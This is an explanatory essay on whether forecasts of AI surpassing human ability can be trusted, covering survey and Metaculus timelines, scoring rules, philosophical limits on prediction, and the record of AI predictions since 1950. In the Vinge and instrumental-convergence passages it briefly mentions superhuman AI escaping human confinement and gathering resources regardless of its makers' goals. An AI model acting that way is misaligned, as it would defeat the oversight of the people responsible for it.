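# Can Forecasts of AI Beyond Human Ability Be Trusted?

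## What an AI forecast is and how its accuracy is judged

An AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Many are about when AI will outperform people at a single test, a profession such as programming, or all intellectual work. Researchers collect forecasts in surveys, websites gather them from volunteers, small research groups calculate them with mathematical models, and the heads of AI companies announce their own. Governments, investors and AI companies act on these forecasts years before anyone can know which were right.

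Forecasts of advanced AI give widely different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post and update probabilities, was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in November 2030. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, thought that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*). Each date is for a different event, so the forecasts do not directly contradict one another.

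### The forms a forecast takes

A forecast is a statement about the future that is precise enough to check later, such as the probability that something will happen by a given date. For example, the AI Futures Project estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. A claim like "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to count as a forecast.

Forecasters can also start with a probability and estimate the date by which an event is that likely to have happened. The date a forecaster gives for a 50% chance is that person's median, while a group's median is the middle answer among its members. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for dates and the rest for probabilities by given years, because earlier surveys had shown that people's answers imply later dates when they are asked for probabilities.

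A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave mid-2032 as his median for the full automation of coding. His 10% date was only five years earlier, in mid-2027, but his 90% date was 2085. Metaculus shows a range beside its medians, from the date by which the crowd sees a 25% chance to the date by which it sees a 75% chance. For general AI, that range was March 2028 to October 2036. An earlier reading of the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of July 2032 and a range from November 2027 to December 2041. Between the two readings, the median moved twenty months earlier, while the start of the range moved four months later. The crowd had come to expect general AI sooner and was more certain about the date.

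A scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote one that ran to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* checks it piece by piece. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen. The post concludes that he got nearly everything right. That may be fair, but its author worked on Kokotajlo's next scenario and chose which claims to count. Because the 2021 scenario gave no probabilities, its accuracy can't be scored. A long scenario is also less likely to come true in full than any one of its parts. If ten steps each have a 90% chance given the steps before, all ten come true only about 35% of the time.

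Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do impose such a slowdown, the 2027 forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

### The milestones

The narrowest milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. Metaculus users, for example, expect the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles, to reach 96.5 before 2027. At that level a benchmark is saturated, meaning the top systems score near the maximum and the test can no longer tell them apart.

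The broader milestones compare machines with people. HLMI and FAOL in the table come from surveys of AI researchers, while the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI milestones come from the AI Futures Project.

| Milestone | Reached when |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | machines working without human help could do every task better than people can, and at lower cost |
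| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | for every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI is at or above human level across most cognitive work (definitions differ) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
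| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are both defined by what machines could feasibly do. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and to exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service. Respondents' forecasts for the two were about seventy years apart, even though the definitions sound similar. Both definitions come from the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

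The initials HLMI have had other meanings too. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they stand for *human-level* machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required machines to do most human professions as well as a typical human. Specialists have confused these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the results of Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had read a much stricter definition. The review also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which Grace and colleagues had told respondents to disregard.

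AGI is defined even more loosely. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of concepts, including the ability to do most economically valuable work, the ability to pursue goals independently, and a score across ten areas of human cognition. A forecasting platform has to pick concrete tests, and they judge that Metaculus's tests are easier to meet than many common definitions, which probably makes its forecast dates earlier. The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to be "much better" than the best humans, meaning that its lead over them must be twice their lead over the median professional.

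A capability can also exist for years before it has much effect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

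### Uneven ability

AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same post called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which consultants using the model GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks beyond them. They also cite a test of general intelligence, modelled on human psychology, on which the later model GPT-5 scored 57%. That score averages strong results in some areas with serious gaps in others, such as long-term memory.

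Some researchers conclude that "When will AGI arrive?" is the wrong question because there is no single quantity to track. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, took a related view. He said the term AGI made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general (*The Guardian*, relayed by HotNews.ro in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026).

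Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering *all* tasks remains coherent however uneven the progress, because AI reaches the threshold when it succeeds at the last task. That seems correct, but the date then depends entirely on the machines' weakest skill, and AI could be doing most of the world's science without meeting the definition. A definition covering *most* tasks avoids this problem, but its date depends on which tasks are on the list and how much each one counts. Progress is hard to interpret under either definition, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

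Because AI abilities are uneven, the milestones can also arrive in an unexpected order. A superhuman AI researcher does not have to do physical work, whereas HLMI includes physical jobs such as plumbing. The 2027 and 2047 dates could therefore, in principle, both be right, although many people who expect automated research in 2027 also expect it to lead quickly to the rest.

### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

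A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone, usually the organiser, declares the answer. Metaculus users expected Italy's gas stores to be 54.7% full on 15 May 2026. The actual figure was 54.26%, so the forecast can now be scored. Resolution sometimes fails. In Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 for an award to a machine that could pass as human in conversation. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, so their forecasts can't be scored.

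Suppose Anna and Ben each give probabilities for the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Anna gave every event a 70% probability, and Ben gave every event 95%. Anna is calibrated because 70% of the events she gave that probability happened. Ben is overconfident because fewer events happened than his probabilities implied.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

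- Anna: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
- Ben: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.27

Answering 50% every time gives exactly 0.25, so Ben would have done better to admit that he had no idea.

Calibration is only part of accuracy, though. Anna's forecasts did not distinguish the seven events that happened from the three that didn't. Someone who gave 90% to the seven and 10% to the three would score 0.01. Ten events is also a very small sample. Even if each event truly had a 70% chance, exactly seven would happen only about 27% of the time, so Anna's perfect match was partly luck.

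Real scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how hard the questions are. When Metaculus reviewed its own forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for a constant 50% and 0.33 for random guessing. Critics had called the crowd's performance close to chance. Metaculus replied that the questions were a factor. If an event's true probability is between 30% and 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect to score worse than 0.207. This is a good defence, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to show that the crowd is well calibrated, and Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts. The score also can't be compared directly with scores on other questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a human crowd at about 0.095 on 177 Metaculus questions, but the difference may only mean that those questions were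 easier.

### Comparison with simple rules

Always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25, which is easy to beat. Suppose there are twenty questions like "Will this government fall this month?", and one government falls. A person who answers 5% to all twenty without following the news scores 0.0475. A professional who scores 0.06 does much better than 0.25 but still worse than someone who just assumes that change is unlikely.

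In AI the rule to beat is more often "the trend continues", because so many of the measured quantities rise year after year. If the top score on a test has gone up ten points a year for three years, predicting another rise shows no skill. A forecast shows skill only if it is closer to the result than a prediction of ten more points. For its AI questions with numerical answers, Metaculus instead compared the crowd with a baseline that is easier to beat than a trend line, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The crowd won easily, scoring 0.096 against 0.172 on a measure similar to the Brier score, where lower is better.

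Simple rules also have a weakness, which is that they can have a perfect record and still fail when the answer matters. The forecast "no AGI this year" has been right every year so far, at least by Metaculus's criteria, but it will be wrong in the year AGI arrives.

### What it means to trust a forecast

A person who trusts a forecast may believe that its probabilities are calibrated, that it beats a simple rule, or that it is good enough for some decision. A forecast can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Anna is calibrated, but anyone who knew that such events happen seven times in ten would have done as well. A forecaster might beat the trend line on every benchmark and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

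Whether a forecast is good enough depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 10% or 40%. A company ordering chips for delivery in 2028 needs a much more precise forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that even a good probability can be of little use to an official, who may know that an event has a 20% chance of happening without knowing whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

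### The missing outcomes

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for forecasts of its arrival. Metaculus's question on general AI may not resolve until 24 December 2199. Until AGI exists, we can identify forecasts that were too early, such as those that predicted it by 2020, but not forecasts that are too late. A forecast of 2100 cannot be proved wrong until AGI arrives sooner or 2100 passes without it.

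For now, the accuracy of long-range AI forecasts can only be inferred from shorter, narrower ones. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecasts near-term progress in the length of task that AI can complete, as well as the date of AGI and the effect of AI on society by 2040. The near-term forecasts can be scored fairly soon, but it is unclear how much we can learn from those scores about the accuracy of the others. Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones, and Metaculus concedes that a good record across its AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

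According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and the next task is to learn how quickly their accuracy falls as questions become less traditional. Questions about the arrival of superintelligence are among the least traditional, and none of that kind have been resolved, so we can't measure how much less accurate AI forecasters are on them.

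## Whether abilities beyond our own can be foreseen in principle

Nobody can yet check forecasts of superintelligence against outcomes, but some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such forecasts must fail, either because nobody can foresee a discovery or because a mind can't predict a better mind. Other critics object only to putting probabilities on an AI catastrophe.

### Popper and future knowledge

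The philosopher Karl Popper was arguing against Marxists and others who believed that history obeys laws from which its next stage can be read off. He called this belief historicism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he gave a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
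3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends on step 2. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's short defence of it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone had understood in 1957 how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. In 1982 he published a longer argument, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

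Popper's argument seems to fit AI well, because progress depends partly on algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The argument rules out writing down those algorithms today, but it leaves room for a probability that someone will make a discovery of a given kind by a given date. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. Someone could likewise have given a probability that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would exist by 2030 without knowing any of its steps. The same article makes a more basic objection. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now, so step 2 is true by definition. Students likewise can't know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't establish that the exam has any such questions.

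Popper's warning about trends is a bigger problem for AI forecasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he held that a trend, unlike a scientific law that applies everywhere, describes one stretch of history and can stop when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and people react to predictions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It began as an observation, but chip companies adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of AI can attract money that speeds the work up, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

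Popper did not deny that trends are useful in practice. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computation, are a good example. But he argued that a trend continues only while the conditions behind it last. A forecaster who extends an AI trend to 2035 should therefore give readers some reason to think that the money, chips and ideas behind it will last until then.

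### Vinge's opaque wall

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first encountered the problem of prediction as a writer. He tried writing a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalls this in a passage quoted at the start of *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI.

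*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point in history at which "our models must be discarded". It says that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate that far already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge went further in a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, calling things "completely unknowable beyond that point".

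Yet Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This is consistent with his argument because the date depends on things people can measure before superintelligence exists, such as the price of chips. His argument gives strong reason to distrust detailed stories about the years after superintelligence arrives, but no reason to distrust arrival dates in particular.

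Even for those years, "completely unknowable" is too strong. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves over very fast connections, and he argued that people could not keep such minds safely confined. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two other writers who thought some things could be foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its makers' values would narrow down what it did there. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. Nielsen's point is the safest but the least informative, because physics permits nearly everything that people hope or fear from AI. Bostrom's forecast is more informative, but it assumes that people will be able to give a superintelligence the values they choose.

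### Predicting a better player

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to prove Vinge's intuition. He calls a system unpredictable if people can't "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even when they know its goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that no one could accurately predict its decisions.

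This proves less than the paper's title suggests. A beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's whole game but can often guess that the grandmaster will recapture after losing a piece, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. Being able to predict a system also doesn't show that the predictor is equally smart. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can read off its next move without understanding chess, which is presumably why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence couldn't surprise them with a better move.

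Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out establishing how a particular program behaves. He also cites a result that weakens his case. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found processes whose large-scale behaviour can be computed by a shortcut, even though their details can't.

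In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a similar split between details and outcomes in chess. He imagines watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. A novice can only guess the move that looks best to a novice, whichever player is moving, but can still confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on the final positions in which he has won. Similarly, a passenger being driven through an unfamiliar city by a friend can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict each turn.

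A thought experiment on Arbital makes the difference more exact. A human plays Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and writes down a probability for each legal move before the program moves. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using those same probabilities. The human's predictions for the next move in any one position are therefore the same for both programs, but the human expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move the human thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the program has probably found something the human missed.

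A player facing Deep Blue can assign perfectly calibrated probabilities to its next move, and those probabilities can still be useless for predicting the winner. If the player gives each of twenty legal moves a 5% chance, exactly one in twenty will be played, as forecast. We can predict the winner because we know that Deep Blue is designed to win and is good at it.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that this is unremarkable, since anyone can predict that a room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the thermostat will switch the heating on. The comparison is fair, and it shows that such a prediction requires knowing the system's goal and having evidence that the system can achieve it. We know Kasparov's goal from the rules of chess, and his past games are evidence that he can achieve it. A superintelligence has no such track record, and Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases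 people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better".

### Known games and the open world

Forecasts are most reliable when people have fixed both the task and the scoring. A person can predict that machines will beat every human at some game, or pass 90% on a benchmark, without knowing how they will do it. Aggregate results can also be easier to predict than individual ones. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nobody can track each molecule, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. Similarly, an average score over thousands of questions may rise quite predictably, even if nobody can tell which questions the next model will get right.

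Methods are much harder to foresee, especially outside games. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and tip the board over. The real world has no such boundary, and a more capable system could use facts that people haven't discovered. People might not recognise a plan based on such facts as good, even if they saw it. People in the tenth century could not have listed the options open to those in the twentieth, although both were ordinary humans.

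Nobody can write a forecasting question about an ability that nobody has thought of, so forecasters may answer their questions about AI accurately and still miss the development that matters most.

A superintelligence's goals are even harder to foresee, because the chess argument starts from a known goal. Arbital has a partial answer. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it was moving energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so a superintelligence might well gather it whatever its goals were. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, supports a forecast about a general tendency, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely a particular system is to harm people, because that also depends on how its makers train and restrict it.

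### Probabilities of catastrophe

A forecaster estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity has to judge both when very capable systems will arrive and what they will then do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give such estimates no weight. They still think people can usefully forecast benchmark scores and economic effects. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching humans on certain graduate exams before 2040, although they thought the exams a poor guide to anything important.

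Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases can be used to estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

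They concede that no event has a single correct reference class. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, noted that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each class has its own frequency, and the statistics don't show which one to use.

A small calculation shows how much the choice can matter for AI. We can estimate the chance that AGI will arrive within the next ten years using Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* tries without success, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next try will succeed, and a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that at least one of the next *m* tries will.

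| Reference class | Tries so far | Tries in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since AI became a field, in 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Years since deep learning took off, in 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| Units of research effort, if total effort doubles every decade | *n* | *n* | about 50% |

None of these is a serious forecast, because the rule ignores nearly everything known about AI. But the answer varies fourfold across the rows, even though the question and formula stay the same. More data would not resolve this, because the rows differ in what counts as a try. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving the answers from several classes and explaining how they weigh them, but choosing the weights still takes judgement.

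The second way to justify a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small ones, can calculate from these how often large ones should occur, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI develops or how governments respond to it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may still be what the historian Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence.

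That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor caution against relying on such a record, arguing that success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises forecasters who exaggerate small risks.

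They support the second point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability. Another does too, but never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters' answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster by Brier score would take about a trillion questions.

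The figure of a trillion depends heavily on the set-up, in which the forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions concern rare events. A test made up only of rare events would be far more sensitive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that. Such a test can therefore detect exaggerated estimates of small risks. We still don't know whether someone who passed it would be good at judging the risk of extinction from AI, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor's objection stands.

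### Whether to give a number at all

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, usually reply that a government can decline to state a probability but still has to decide what to do. If it rejects a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, it acts as though the chance of harm were below 1%. Critics can at least dispute an explicit number. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the use of probabilities in policy against Narayanan and Kapoor. She had a professional interest in the question because she was a product manager at Metaculus.

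The reply is right that nobody can avoid the decision, but a decision reveals much less than a number does. A government might reject the precaution because it puts the probability at 0.9%, because it puts it at one in a million, or because its cabinet couldn't agree. Publishing "0.38%" suggests a precision that nobody has. Readers may not use such a number well either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

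Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability it can't justify to them. The Bayesian reply doesn't answer this objection, which is political and not an objection in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. However, they also claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of catastrophe, and a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know. That claim is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

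In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people can calculate the odds or measure them from experience, as with dice or car accidents, from "uncertainty", where they can do neither. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would give a 50% chance of drawing red from either. Someone then draws ten times from each urn, putting the ball back each time, and gets red every time. The chance of another red is still 50% for the first urn but about 92% for the second, assuming every mixture seemed equally likely at the start.

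The two 50% forecasts deserved different treatment because one of them could change completely after ten draws. AI forecasts differ in the same way. A forecast of a 10% chance that a benchmark score will stall next year may rest on years of measurements, so one more result should not change it much. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction rests on very little evidence, and a single good piece of evidence about how superhuman systems behave could reasonably change it to 1% or 50%. Officials who receive both forecasts need to know how well supported each one is. For the extinction forecast, they may do better to look for measures that make sense whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

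## AI predictions from 1950 to 2015 and what became of them

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed without it. This is a reason for caution about today's forecasts, but a weaker one than it seems, because the famous predictions poorly represent what researchers expected at the time and the most quoted study of past predictions contains a serious mistake.

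### The famous predictions

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted when machines would start to do well at it. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions in a lecture published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes all four. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many other early predictions and read them in context.

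| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average questioner will wrongly identify the machine at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | Missed; language models passed tests of this kind in the 2020s |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed by thirty years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; a program settled an open problem in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996 |
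| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |

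The chess prediction had a clear test, and it came true after forty years instead of ten. Some of the others are hard to judge because they use words like "important" and "considerable". According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman complained at the time that it was irresponsible to talk of machines that think and create without carefully saying what that meant. Simon never conceded, and in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is hard to accept, at least for chess.

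Writers usually date Simon's prediction about "any work" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. This only partly defends the prediction, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon could therefore consistently believe what he wrote, that machines would be technically able to do any work, and in 1980 they were nowhere near able to.

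The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His estimate was 1978 in 1962, and 1994, give or take ten years, in 1970. His date moved sixteen years later in the eight years between those two estimates, and his ranges were still too narrow.

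In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". This is one of the most notorious AI predictions, but he may never have made it. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Other errors in the article give good reason to believe him. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to roam the Moon for months.

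### What other researchers expected

Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The best evidence of what researchers thought is a 1972 poll by Donald Michie, who asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) and warned that nobody yet had an objective basis for such forecasts. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty.

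Katja Grace pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of these answers had not yet proved wrong, and that the group did not seem especially optimistic. But the fifty-year mark passed in 2022 without a system that many people would call human-level, so nearly three in five of the answers, and the group's median, were too early. Still, about two in five were right, a far better record than that of the famous predictions. The poll didn't ask how confident anyone was, so we can't score it further.

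Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the subject until 2005. Individual predictions also became rare, with only three from between 1971 and 1992 in the collection he examined. He thinks researchers had learned from their early failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's knowledge of one narrow task, and senior researchers warned in 1984 that high expectations could lead to an "AI winter". The common belief that experts have been promising human-level AI continuously since the 1950s is therefore mistaken.

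### The sceptics

The best-known early sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He argued that various kinds of intelligent behaviour were impossible for a "digital computer", and he set no deadline. Read literally, he was wrong, because today's AI systems run on digital computers. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus meant computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and that his criticisms of those methods were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser reports that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also found much of the critique correct. Dreyfus did less well on chess. He mocked the programs of the day for not reaching even amateur level, and in 1967 the program Mac Hack beat him. He replied that he had only been describing the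 programs that existed.

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation takes intuition. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play draughts. Computers now both translate and learn.

More limited doubts held up better. In 1966 an American advisory committee correctly reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and "none is in immediate prospect". In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells "within the next decade or two" unless brain science had a breakthrough. He was right about those two decades. He also called the approach important in the long run, and simulated nerve cells are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Dreyfus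 and Taube went wrong when they extended a good point about the methods of their time to all computers.

### The study of 95 predictions

The most frequently cited study is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It draws on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on the risks of AI, found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median of a group's answers. If someone had predicted only superintelligence, or something slightly below human level, he kept that date unchanged.

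The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 dates (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the predictor wrong during their career.

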